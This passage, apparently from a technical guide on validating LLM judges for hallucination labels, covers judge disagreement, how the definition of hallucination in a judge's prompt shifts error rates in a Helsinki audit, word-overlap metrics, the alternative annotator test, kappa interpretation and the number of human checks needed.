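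The 95.3% accuracy excludes the 147 discarded answers, on which GPT-5 mini contradicted itself. Its accuracy before the discards was between 88.3% and 95.7%, depending on how many of its first verdicts on those answers were right. The second question never revisited answers that GPT-5 mini had accepted, so it could remove false alarms but not misses.

These error rates also don't carry over to other questions. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-5 mini flagged only 7.6% of Llama-3.3-70B's remaining answers as hallucinated. A false-alarm rate of 8.5% would have produced more flags than that even if every answer had been right. The false-alarm rate on TriviaQA must therefore be lower, unless almost every flag was wrong, which is hard to believe given how well the detectors predicted the flags.

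The discard rates also vary a great deal between datasets:

| Dataset | Answers discarded |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2.6–3.4% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 6.9–12.8% |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 9.6–17.5% |
| SQuAD (questions about set passages) | 17.8–24.7% |

These are shares of all answers, although only flagged answers could be discarded. GPT-5 mini flagged 3,212 of Llama-3.3-70B's test answers on SQuAD, then reversed its judgment on 1,386 of them (43%). SQuAD's questions were written about particular passages that the models did not see, so a reasonable answer may well differ from the reference.

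Discarding these answers probably removed many bad labels. It also removed many of the hardest cases, so the detectors' AUCs are likely higher than they would be on all answers. The comparison between detectors is still fair, because every detector was tested on the same remaining answers.

### Changing the judge

Fujikawa and Sato also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 relabel 3,600 of the short answers, without retraining the detectors. The two judges agreed on 94.1% of them, with an average κ of 0.86. Every detector's average AUC fell by 0.013 to 0.024. The order of the leading detectors stayed the same, but the top one's lead shrank from 0.005 to 0.002. Letting Claude search the web for the difficult cases changed little.

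The drop was largest on the biomedical questions, at 0.04 to 0.06. Claude flagged fewer answers there, and most of the disagreements were over partly correct lists. Whether a list with one wrong item counts as correct depends on the labelling rule, so these disagreements are as much about the rule as about the facts.

The drop was small given how much the judges disagreed. If we treat GPT-5 mini's labels as the truth and both judges flag the same share of answers, the factor a + b − 1 in the AUC formula equals Cohen's kappa. With κ = 0.86, random disagreements would have lowered the best detector's AUC from 0.897 to about 0.84, but it fell only to 0.879. The judges must have disagreed mostly on answers that got middling scores from the detector, or on answers where its scores fitted Claude's label better than GPT-5 mini's.

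This affects how to interpret the last of Obeso and colleagues' four checks, in which Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 of the long answers. With Opus's labels in place of Sonnet 4's, the Llama-3.1-8B detector's AUC rose from 0.910 to 0.923 and the Llama-3.3-70B detector's rose from 0.933 to 0.941. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the labels depend little on which model produces them.

The rise is mildly encouraging, because the scores should have fallen if the detectors had mainly learned mistakes peculiar to Sonnet. But the researchers compared only the AUCs, not the labels. In Fujikawa and Sato's test, changing about one label in 17 moved the best detector's AUC by less than 0.02, so Sonnet and Opus could easily have disagreed that often. Both models also come from Anthropic, and models from the same company tend to share errors. Any false alarms they shared would also have left the AUC stable.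 Counting how often Sonnet and Opus gave the same entity the same label would have measured their agreement directly, and human labels for a sample of those entities could have exposed the shared errors.

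## The Helsinki audit of hallucination labels: errors caused by the definition

Two judges can agree on every fact and still label an answer differently because they define a wrong answer differently. Fujikawa and Sato's two judges often disagreed in this way about partly correct lists. Valjakka and colleagues, at the University of Helsinki, measured the effect of the definition. GPT-5.4 rejected 98% of a small model's correct answers with one definition in its prompt and 27% of them with another.

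### Two meanings of "hallucinated"

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when a user asks where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general knowledge might not, because it is true. Early work on translation and summarisation identified hallucinations by comparing a model's output with a source text, and later work used "hallucination" for statements that are false about the world.

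Benchmarks for hallucination detectors often blur the two meanings. A typical benchmark has questions with short reference answers. A model answers the questions, and an automatic method labels each answer by comparing it with the reference. Let R be the reference, and write R ⊨ c if R gives enough evidence for the claim c. Valjakka and colleagues define two labelling criteria:

Reference faithfulness: an answer is hallucinated if it contains any claim c for which R ⊨ c does not hold.

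Factual correctness: an answer is hallucinated if it contains any claim c for which R ⊨ not-c, or any specific claim that is false.

The first criterion requires the reference to support every claim, and the second requires that no claim be false. They give different labels when a correct answer adds a true detail that the reference does not contain. One question in the audit is which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference is "Melbourne". A model answered Melbourne and added that it is the capital of the state of Victoria. The other answers in this table are invented for comparison.

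| Answer | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | correct | correct |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | hallucinated | correct |
| Melbourne, the capital of Queensland | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| Sydney | hallucinated | hallucinated |

If the reference is true, any claim it supports is also true, so no answer can be faithful to the reference but factually wrong. If a judge applied reference faithfulness perfectly and we scored it against factual correctness, its only errors would therefore be false alarms, where it flags a correct answer that the reference doesn't support.

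Other studies use different rules. The annotation rules of *SMILE* (2025), a method for scoring answers, would accept the Queensland answer because its main point is right. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) counts refusals as hallucinations, whereas the Helsinki rules don't count "I am not sure" as one. A complete definition would also specify which date and evidence to judge answers by.

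Either criterion can be appropriate. Someone checking a summary of a company report wants to know whether the report supports it, and may well not want true facts from elsewhere. The problem arises when a benchmark is meant to measure truth but its labels measure support from a one-word reference.

### What changed when the prompt changed

Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered all of them, giving 900 answers. One annotator labelled every answer for factual correctness, first comparing it with the reference and then consulting outside sources if the reference wasn't enough to decide. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271 (κ = 0.81).

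Seven judges then labelled the answers with three prompts. The first prompt defines a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or doesn't support, and forbids outside knowledge. The second counts only contradictions and specific details that are false, and breaks the decision into steps. The third adds rules for special cases.

The contrast was sharpest for GPT-5.4 on the 300 answers from Mistral. With the first prompt:

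| | GPT-5.4: correct | GPT-5.4: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Human: correct (147) | 3 | 144 |
| Human: hallucinated (153) | 0 | 153 |

With the second prompt:

| | GPT-5.4: correct | GPT-5.4: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Human: correct (147) | 107 | 40 |
| Human: hallucinated (153) | 17 | 136 |

The model, the answers and the human labels are the same in both tables. In the first table, q1 is 3/147, or 0.02, and q0 is 1. Youden's J and κ are both 0.02, so the model-generated labels carry almost no information about which answers are true. In the second table, q1 is 107/147, or 0.73, q0 is 136/153, or 0.89, and J and κ are both 0.62.

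The first table shows many false alarms and no misses, as we would expect from the definitions if the judge were strict about faithfulness. GPT-5.4 may therefore have done what the prompt asked, but we can't say how well, because nobody labelled the answers by hand under the faithfulness criterion.

The second prompt is also harder to apply, because the judge has to decide whether an added detail is true, not just compare two texts as in the first. A one-word reference rarely has enough information to decide this, which probably explains some of the 17 new misses.

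Adding up the counts for all three sets of answers gives these rates for each judge:

| Judge | False alarms, first prompt | Misses, first prompt | J | False alarms, second prompt | Misses, second prompt | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 1% | 0.23 | 15% | 12% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 mini | 51% | 4% | 0.45 | 12% | 16% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 nano | 34% | 12% | 0.53 | 13% | 22% | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 11% | 0.72 | 11% | 14% | 0.75 |
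| Gemma-2-9B | 36% | 15% | 0.49 | 10% | 34% | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56% | 12% | 0.32 | 19% | 30% | 0.51 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43% | 27% | 0.30 | 5% | 65% | 0.30 |

The second prompt lowered the false-alarm rate and raised the miss rate for every judge. For six of the seven, the false-alarm rate fell by more than the miss rate rose, so J increased. A developer who wants only true answers for training, and has plenty to choose from, might still prefer the first prompt. With it, GPT-5.4 accepted only 122 of the 900 answers, but 97% of those were correct, compared with 90% of the 470 it accepted with the second. The smaller set would probably consist mostly of bare answers, though, and a model trained on it might learn to give very short answers.

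The definition of hallucination also affects comparisons between models. Under the human labels, Mistral hallucinated in 51% of its answers and Llama in 45%, a gap of 6 points. Under GPT-5.4's labels, the rates were 99% and 81% with the first prompt, a gap of 18 points, and 59% and 47% with the second, a gap of 12 points. The faithfulness criterion penalizes models more heavily when they add more detail, whether or not the detail is true.

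### Why Claude changed so little

Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly the same J with both prompts. On Mistral's answers it made 28 false alarms and 18 misses with the first prompt, and 24 and 20 with the second. A judge that applied the first prompt literally would have rejected every answer containing a false claim. Claude accepted 43 of the 401 answers that the annotator had labelled hallucinated, while GPT-5.4 accepted 4. Unless many of those human labels are wrong, Claude agreed with the annotator partly because it did not follow the instruction strictly, so its agreement is weak evidence that it is the better judge. The same leniency would be a fault when checking summaries against a source.

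Judges differ in how closely they follow a reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and tested whether judges still graded by them. On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, because it often relied on its training instead. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The contrast in the Helsinki audit would make sense if GPT-5.4 follows the reference as GPT-5 does and Claude follows it less closely. But the swapped-reference study included no Claude model, and Valjakka and colleagues do not establish the cause.

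### Was it the definition or the wording?

The second prompt is longer and more carefully organised than the first, so it might have worked better for that reason alone. To separate this effect from that of the definition, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a structured version of the faithfulness prompt and a short version of the factual one. GPT-5 mini then labelled all 900 answers with each of the four prompts.

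| Criterion | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference faithfulness | κ = 0.41 (266 false alarms, 13 misses) | κ = 0.31 (317 false alarms, 15 misses) |
| Factual correctness | κ = 0.71 (60 false alarms, 67 misses) | κ = 0.74 (56 false alarms, 60 misses) |

Changing the criterion from faithfulness to factuality raised κ by 0.31 in the short format and 0.43 in the structured one. Adding structure to the factuality prompt raised κ by only 0.025, which could be due to chance. Adding structure to the faithfulness prompt lowered it by 0.10, possibly because clearer instructions led GPT-5 mini to apply the wrong rule more strictly. The longer third prompt did not consistently improve on the second.

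A simple prompt is enough for developers. Most of the effect of the short factual version comes from one line: "Information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true."

Valjakka and colleagues also tested directly whether added details cause the false alarms. They started with 140 answers that both annotators had labelled correct. GPT-5.6 Sol reduced each one to its core answer only by deleting words. People checked the results and discarded two that had lost the core answer. The average length fell from 48 words to 16.

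GPT-5 mini then judged both versions of the remaining 138 answers with the first prompt. Its false-alarm rate fell from 52.9% (73 answers) to 23.2% (32 answers). The label changed from "hallucinated" to "correct" for 45 answers, including the one about Melbourne, and from "correct" to "hallucinated" for 4.

Added material therefore accounts for more than half of these false alarms. The share may be higher, because the people who checked the shortened answers looked only at whether the core was intact, and some of the 32 may still contain details that the reference lacks. Some of the deleted material was not factual detail. For example, one answer to a question about owning a gun opened with a disclaimer about being an AI assistant, then discussed self-defence in general terms.

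### Small judges and models judging themselves

Before the main test, all seven judges passed a check of six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true added detail. Llama-3-8B still missed 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinated answers with the second prompt. Its J was 0.30 with both prompts, so the new definition replaced false alarms with misses without making its labels more informative. A small model may lack the knowledge to distinguish true details from false ones, so it accepts nearly every answer when instructed not to penalise unsupported details.

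Gemma and Llama also judged their own answers. With the second prompt, Gemma's κ on its own answers rose from 0.46 to 0.62, while Llama's fell from 0.37 to 0.30 and its misses rose from 36 to 85. Neither model had its highest miss rate on its own answers, although models in other studies readily accept their own errors. Llama missed 63% of its own hallucinated answers, compared with 51% of Gemma's and 76% of Mistral's, and Gemma's miss rate on its own answers also fell between its rates for the other two models. The three models' errors may differ in difficulty, so this is weak evidence against self-preference, and Valjakka and colleagues don't base any conclusions on these rows.

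### Labels from word overlap and entailment

Many detector studies have labeled answers by their similarity to the reference, without using a judge. They often measure similarity with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The score combines the fraction of the answer's words that are in that sequence with the fraction of the reference's words that are. Studies usually label an answer correct if it scores above 0.3 or 0.5.

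With a one-word reference, an answer of n words that contains the word once scores

ROUGE-L = 2 / (n + 1)

A correct answer longer than five words therefore scores below 0.3. The Melbourne answer has 19 words and scores 0.1. A false answer can score much higher if it is worded like the reference. One reference in the audit is that Greek and Roman statues were painted in vibrant hues. "Greek and Roman statues were left in plain marble" scores 0.67 against it.

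Valjakka and colleagues tested ROUGE-L, BERTScore (which compares the meanings of words instead of the words themselves) and an entailment model, which estimates whether the reference implies the answer. For the first two, they chose the threshold on some of the human-labelled answers and applied it to the rest. These are the combined rates for all 900 answers:

| Label source | False alarms | Misses | J |
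|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 13% | 49% | 0.39 |
| BERTScore | 29% | 31% | 0.40 |
| Entailment model, standard threshold | 94% | 1% | 0.05 |
| Entailment model, best threshold | 37% | 30% | 0.33 |

The entailment model measures little besides faithfulness to the reference, and almost all its errors are false alarms. It did worse than BERTScore even with a threshold chosen to fit the test answers.

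ROUGE-L seems to err in the opposite direction, though this depends on the threshold. The best thresholds here were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3, because the answers were long and the references short. Janiak and colleagues used 0.3 and found the reverse. On 200 answers that three people had checked, ROUGE-L caught 96% of the hallucinations, but only 40% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. GPT-4o mini also caught 96%, and 74% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these figures would not hold for ordinary answers.

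ROUGE-L labels can make a poor detector look good. One simple detector measures how predictable an answer's words were to the model. On Mistral's answers to Google search questions, its AUROC fell from 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels to 0.584 with GPT-4o mini's. The paper's headline figure for this drop is 45.9%, which is the difference divided by the lower score. As a share of the ROUGE-L score, the drop is 31%.

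Length is a likely reason. ROUGE-L penalises long answers, so a detector that responds to length can predict ROUGE-L's labels without measuring whether the answers are true. In *The Illusion of Progress*, detectors based only on answer length did as well as some sophisticated ones. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic measures of hallucination on text from 37 models and also found that they often failed to match human judgement. Language-model judges, GPT-4 in particular, did best overall.

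### Why more labels or more judges don't help

Errors caused by the definition all bias the estimated hallucination rate in the same direction, so a larger sample narrows the confidence interval without correcting the estimate. With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 labelled 297 of Mistral's 300 answers (99%) as hallucinated, compared with 51% in the human labels. The 95% Wilson interval for GPT-5.4's figure runs from 97.1% to 99.7%. With 30,000 answers and the same rate, it would run from 98.9% to 99.1%.

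A majority vote fails for a related reason. GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of Mistral's 147 correct answers with the first prompt, and GPT-5 mini rejected 117, so both must have rejected at least 144 + 117 − 147 = 114 of the same answers. Claude wrongly rejected only 28 by itself, but if it joined them as a third judge, the panel would still reject at least 114 of the 147 correct answers, or about 78%. Dawid-Skene would also adopt the verdict of the two judges that agree.

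Asking one judge several times helps little either. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had a small Qwen3 model choose the better of two responses and took the majority of repeated votes. Its accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. In Kohli's test of nine judges, the shared errors were skewed towards contradiction. Only 16.5% of the items were contradictions according to the human majority, but when all nine judges were wrong, they wrongly labelled the item a contradiction 51% of the time. The judges may have applied a broader definition of contradiction than the human annotators did.

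Agreement between annotators doesn't solve the problem either. Two annotators who follow the faithfulness criterion could agree perfectly and still reject the Melbourne answer. FActScore's freelancers similarly agreed with each other because they all relied on Wikipedia.

A vague definition causes a different problem, because each annotator interprets it in their own way. Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025), in *FECT*, had people check claims about customer service calls, such as why a customer chose a particular health plan. Without guidance, agreement between two annotators was κ = 0.28. It rose to 0.58 after the researchers spelled out what evidence each part of a claim needed, and to 0.82 after they also dropped the claims that people could reasonably label either way. Dropping such claims makes the benchmark cleaner, but a judge in everyday use will still have to label them.

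Researchers can keep these items and let annotators mark more than one label as reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge that best matched a single "gold" label performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed several defensible labels.

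### How far the figures carry over

The Helsinki error counts depend on one annotator's labels. The second annotator's labels were used only to measure agreement, which was lower on TruthfulQA (κ = 0.69) than on the other two sets. The annotators could use AI tools to check facts, though not as the sole basis for a label. If those tools made some of the same mistakes as the judges, the judges would look more accurate than they are. These problems are very unlikely to explain the large differences between the first two prompts, but they might explain small differences between judges.

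Valjakka and colleagues capped answers at 96 or 128 tokens, and 258 of the 900 ended mid-text. With the second prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Longer answers contain more claims that the judge or the annotator can get wrong, so the error rates could be higher still for answers several paragraphs long.

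The three models that wrote the answers were small and hallucinated in 38% to 51% of them. A judge's flags would be less reliable for a stronger model. If 95% of the stronger model's answers were correct and GPT-5 mini's error rates stayed the same, only 9% of the answers GPT-5 mini flagged with the first prompt would be hallucinated. The second prompt, which used the right definition, would raise that to only 27%.

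## The alternative annotator test and the size of a human check

Even when everyone uses the same definition of a wrong answer, people and model judges disagree about some claims, so a developer has to decide how much disagreement is acceptable. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that a model passes if it agrees with a group of human annotators about as well as the group's own members do. The test often needs only 50 to 100 items, but it doesn't measure how many labels are wrong. Measuring that takes several hundred items, and far more if false claims are rare.

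### How the test works

In the alternative annotator test, several people and a model label the same claims. The test leaves out one person, annotator j, and scores both the model and annotator j on each claim by the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as they did.

Say three people label a claim "false", "true" and "true", and the model labels it "true". If the test leaves out annotator 1, the model scores 1 and annotator 1 scores 0. If it leaves out annotator 2, the other two disagree, so the model and annotator 2 tie at 0.5.

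Across all claims, this gives two shares:

ρf = share of claims on which the model scores at least as high as annotator j

ρh = share of claims on which annotator j scores at least as high as the model

Ties count toward both. Because a model's labels are much cheaper, the test lets the model do slightly worse than the annotator, by an allowance ε. The null hypothesis is that the model falls short by at least that much:

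ρf ≤ ρh − ε

A one-sided t-test checks this. For each claim, let d be 1 if the annotator scored higher, −1 if the model did, and 0 for a tie. With n claims, an average of d̄ and a standard deviation of s,

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

A strongly negative t is evidence that the model falls short by less than ε.

The test repeats this for each of the m annotators, which gives the model several chances to succeed by luck. Calderon and colleagues therefore apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with

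(i / m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

It then finds the largest p-value at or below its threshold, and rejects the null hypothesis for that p-value and for every smaller one. For three annotators, the thresholds are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The winning rate ω is the share of annotators for whom the test rejects the null hypothesis, and the model passes if ω is at least 0.5.

### A small example

Three human annotators and a judge label 100 claims true or false. The judge disagrees with all three annotators on 12 claims. It agrees with the other two against annotator 1 on 10 claims, against annotator 2 on 4 and against annotator 3 on 15. All other comparisons are ties.

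| Annotator left out | Annotator scores higher | Model scores higher | ρh | ρf | p-value, ε = 0.15 | p-value, ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.003 | 0.046 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.039 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.0004 | 0.007 |

With ε = 0.15, the two smallest p-values are within their thresholds but the largest, 0.039, is not, so ω is 2/3 and the judge passes. With ε = 0.10 and the same labels, only 0.007 is within its threshold, so ω is 1/3 and the judge fails.

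The test's result depends heavily on ε. In Calderon and colleagues' data, nearly every model passed when ε was above 0.3 and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. They recommend 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, with lower values when the annotators agree poorly. The value is higher for experts because their time costs more, which makes sense for a research budget, but the harm a wrong label does in a training set doesn't depend on how much the replaced annotator was paid.

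### Which models passed

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models passed in 25 of 56 combinations of model and dataset. GPT-4o passed on six datasets. Three of its results show how a relative standard differs from a fixed one:

| Dataset | How often two annotators agree | GPT-4o matches the majority | ω | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
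| WAX (how two words are related, 16 options) | 33% | 38% | 0.5 | pass |
| MT-Bench (which chatbot reply is better) | 66% | 68% | 0 | fail |
| Framing (yes-or-no questions about climate articles) | 79% | 80% | 1.0 | pass |

GPT-4o passed the test on WAX even though it matched the majority label on barely more than a third of items, because the annotators rarely agreed with each other either. The pass therefore means only that another annotator would probably have done no better.

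The number of items needed depends on ε. With ε = 0.2, the best model for each dataset usually began to pass with fewer than 100 items, and in half the datasets with fewer than 50. With ε = 0.1, it typically needed 100 to 150 items. On three datasets, including MT-Bench, more items did not help. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators, because two provide no consensus to compare with, and at least 30 items for the t-test to be valid.

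Other researchers have used the test at about this scale. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a study of what the parts of a language model do, applied it to two Gemini judges with three graduate students as annotators, 50 items per task and ε = 0.15, and both judges passed.

### How a useless judge can pass

None of the ten datasets required annotators to research whether claims are true. The closest is SummEval, for which experts rated summaries on several qualities, including consistency with the source article. They gave 89% of summaries the top consistency score of 5. Mistral-7B also gave mostly 5s and was the only model to pass the test on consistency, although its ratings across SummEval hardly correlated with the experts' (0.12). Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always answered 5 would pass.

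This is a serious problem for factuality labels, because most claims by a good model are true. Suppose 5 of 100 claims are false, three people label all 100 correctly, and a judge labels every claim "true". Each person scores higher than the judge on 5 claims and ties on the rest, so d̄ is 0.05. Even with ε = 0.10, each p-value is about 0.012, and the judge passes with ω = 1 although its Youden's J is 0.

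Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that weights each claim by the inverse frequency of its majority label. The 5 false claims together then carry as much weight as the 95 true ones, ρf falls to 0.5, and the judge fails. But the weighting also reduces the effective sample from 100 claims to about 19, fewer than the t-test needs. For factuality labels, a developer should use the weighted version and include many more false claims in the sample.

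No weighting can detect mistakes that the annotators share. A judge that repeated the errors of DeepMind's freelancers, who could consult only Wikipedia, would do well on this test. A developer who has one fact-checker whose labels are much more reliable can use another version of the test, which compares how closely the model and the ordinary annotators agree with that person.

### Fixed cut-offs for kappa

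Many papers instead report Cohen's kappa and describe it with a word from a standard scale, published by J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch in 1977. On this scale, agreement is slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch used these bands to discuss an example in which neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis, and they acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. The scale also doesn't account for how much harm a wrong label does.

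The band a judge falls into also depends on the share of claims that are true. The judge in the first section, which was right on 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones, would have "substantial" agreement if 70% of claims were true (κ = 0.77) and "moderate" agreement if 90% were (κ = 0.59).

Researchers also apply the Landis and Koch names loosely. *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark of appeal court judgments, describes κ = 0.452 as substantial, though it is moderate on that scale. Many samples are also too small to place a judge in one band. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports κ = 0.633 from 50 items and calls it substantial, but an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.44 to 0.82, or from "moderate" to "almost perfect".

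A cut-off is easier to defend if it comes from a particular use. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends κ of about 0.6 because a judge at that level makes a human-labelled sample as useful as one roughly 1.5 times its size. This supports using the judge to estimate an average score, but it doesn't show that the judge's individual labels are good enough for training.

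### Comparing a judge's kappa with people's

The kappa between a model and human annotators is more informative alongside the kappa between two people on the same items. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) trained detectors for citations to documents that don't support the sentence citing them. Llama-3.1-70B labelled the citations of two smaller Llama models, and two people checked 50 labels for each model. The people agreed with each other at κ = 0.71. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with them at an average of 0.68, with 0.64 for one model's citations and 0.71 for the other's.

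If all three labellers make independent errors and call citations hallucinated about equally often, then

κ(judge, human) / κ(human, human) = J(judge) / J(human)

The ratio here is 0.96, so the judge's labels would be nearly as informative as one person's. The same formula implies that a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other, although *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, calls agreement between people a ceiling. If the people's false alarms and misses roughly balance, κ = 0.71 between them implies that each has a J of about 0.84. A perfect judge would then agree with each of them at κ = 0.84.

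Dassen and colleagues conclude that the judge is a reliable stand-in for people. Their estimate is probably about right, but the sample is small. Only 19% of the larger model's citations were labelled hallucinated, so 50 random labels would include about nine hallucinated citations. With those proportions, the interval for κ = 0.64 runs from roughly 0.36 to 0.92, so the judge could be much worse than the two people.

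*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) used GPT-4o to label answers in English and Arabic, partly because the automatic similarity score used in earlier work performs poorly on Arabic. Part of its data comes from TruthfulQA. The two annotators in the Helsinki audit reached only κ = 0.69 on other models' answers to TruthfulQA questions, so a judge with a similar kappa on that part of the data may be doing about as well as a person.

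An alternative to kappa called AC1 is less affected by skewed labels. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as

Pe = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share of items that the two labellers put in one of the two categories. If both labellers use the two categories about equally often, AC1 is close to kappa and adds little.

The two coefficients can differ greatly when labels are skewed. The judge in the first section that labelled every claim "true" when 5% were false has a κ of 0 but an AC1 of 0.95. AC1 avoids the kappa paradox, but it gives a nearly perfect score to a judge that never catches a false claim. Reporting the false-alarm and miss rates separately avoids both problems.

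### What a careful human label requires

All these comparisons depend on the quality of the human labels. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes how much work good labels take. Its benchmark, JSFactCheckBench, contains 1,913 claims from language models' answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. One answer wrongly stated that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money.

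Each claim has a reference date because nearly half of the questions have answers that may change over time, such as whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app. Without a date, an annotator and a judge could give different labels and both be right.

The researchers also limited the evidence in advance to 1,397 domains that outside institutions had vetted, including the sites of governments, newspapers and listed companies. They excluded two fact-checking sites that might have revealed the verdict. Three professional annotators then read up to ten pages per claim, independently labelled the claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and recorded the passage behind each verdict.

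Even with this much care, 29% of the claims were labeled "not enough information" in the end. A single verdict of "supported" or "refuted" also overrode any number of "not enough information" labels, so some final labels depend on evidence that one person found.

To test the labels, two more people relabelled 50 claims. Both matched the original label on 47 of them (94%, with a Wilson interval of 84% to 98%). But they saw the passage that the original annotators had chosen, so this tests whether people interpret the same evidence in the same way. It would not reveal that the original annotators had overlooked a better source.

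The labelling cost about $7.50 per claim. At that price, 100 claims for an alternative annotator test would cost $750.

### How many claims to check

A developer who wants to know how often a judge is right needs a larger sample. To estimate an agreement rate p to within a margin e with 95% confidence, the approximate number of items is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

For p = 0.9 and e = 0.03, this is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384 items. The costs below use the price from JSFactCheckBench.

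| Margin around 90% agreement | Items | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 138 | $1,040 |
| ±3 points | 384 | $2,880 |
| ±2 points | 864 | $6,480 |
| ±1 point | 3,457 | $25,930 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many items. The 100 items that often suffice for the alternative annotator test would give an interval of 83% to 94%.

A developer should also spread the sample over many answers, since errors within one answer tend to be correlated. JSFactCheckBench has about 11 claims per answer.

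Measuring the miss rate takes many more claims when false ones are rare. In JSFactCheckBench, 13% of the claims are refuted, so a random sample of 384 would contain about 50 refuted claims. If a judge caught 45 of them, the interval for the share of false claims it catches would run from 79% to 96%. Narrowing that to about 3 points either way would take 384 refuted claims. Finding that many by random sampling would mean labelling about 2,940 claims, which would cost $22,000 and is more than the 1,913 claims in the whole benchmark.

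### Sampling rare errors more efficiently

A developer can't pick out the false claims in advance, but already has the judge's label for every claim. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* uses these labels to draw a sample with equal numbers of each. The judge had labelled about 79% of facts "supported", so a person who always answered "supported" would have agreed with it on about 79% of a random sample. On the balanced sample, that person would agree with it on only 50%.

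The raw agreement in a sample like this doesn't apply to the full dataset. Suppose 5% of claims are false and a judge is right on 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones. It flags 14% of all claims as false. Only 32% of the flagged claims are really false, while 99.4% of the claims it accepts are true. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the judge would be right on only 66%. Weighting the groups by their real sizes gives the correct figure:

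0.14 × 32% + 0.86 × 99.4% = 90%

Equal numbers also aren't best for every purpose. The next table compares three ways to divide 384 checks for this judge. The third assumes that the judge outputs confidence scores, and that the accepted claims with the lowest scores, a tenth of the whole dataset, contain 80% of its misses. All margins are approximate and weight the groups by their real sizes.

| Checks spent on | Misses expected in the sample | Margin for the miss rate | Margin for the share of flags that are right |
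|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 2 | ±13 points | ±13 points |
| 192 flagged, 192 accepted | 1 | ±17 points | ±7 points |
| 51 flagged, 139 accepted with low confidence, 194 other accepted | 6 | ±10 points | ±13 points |

A developer collecting false claims for a hallucination detector mainly needs to know how many flags are right, so the equal split is best. But it makes the estimate of the miss rate less precise, because all the misses are among the claims that the judge accepted. To measure misses, the developer needs a way to predict where they are, such as low confidence or a second judge's objection. The third plan estimates the miss rate about as precisely as 700 random checks would. It would lose this advantage if the judge's confidence were unrelated to its errors, as may be the case for widespread misconceptions.

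### When annotators label different claims

To save money, projects often give each person a different set of claims. This works for estimating how often the judge matches a human label, but it leaves few claims for comparing people with each other. If two people label the same 5% of 400 claims, they share 20. If they agree on 18 of those, the interval for their agreement rate is 70% to 97%, which is too wide to show whether the judge does as well as a person.

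SnipVote's *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (2026), an AI-written summary of a paper with that title, reports that with 5% overlap between pairs of annotators, developers would make the wrong decision about using a judge 25% of the time and would pick the wrong judge as the best of ten 65% of the time. The summary recommends about 25% overlap for judges that are not borderline. It also reports that choosing the shared items from informative groups rather than at random can halve the number of good judges wrongly rejected.

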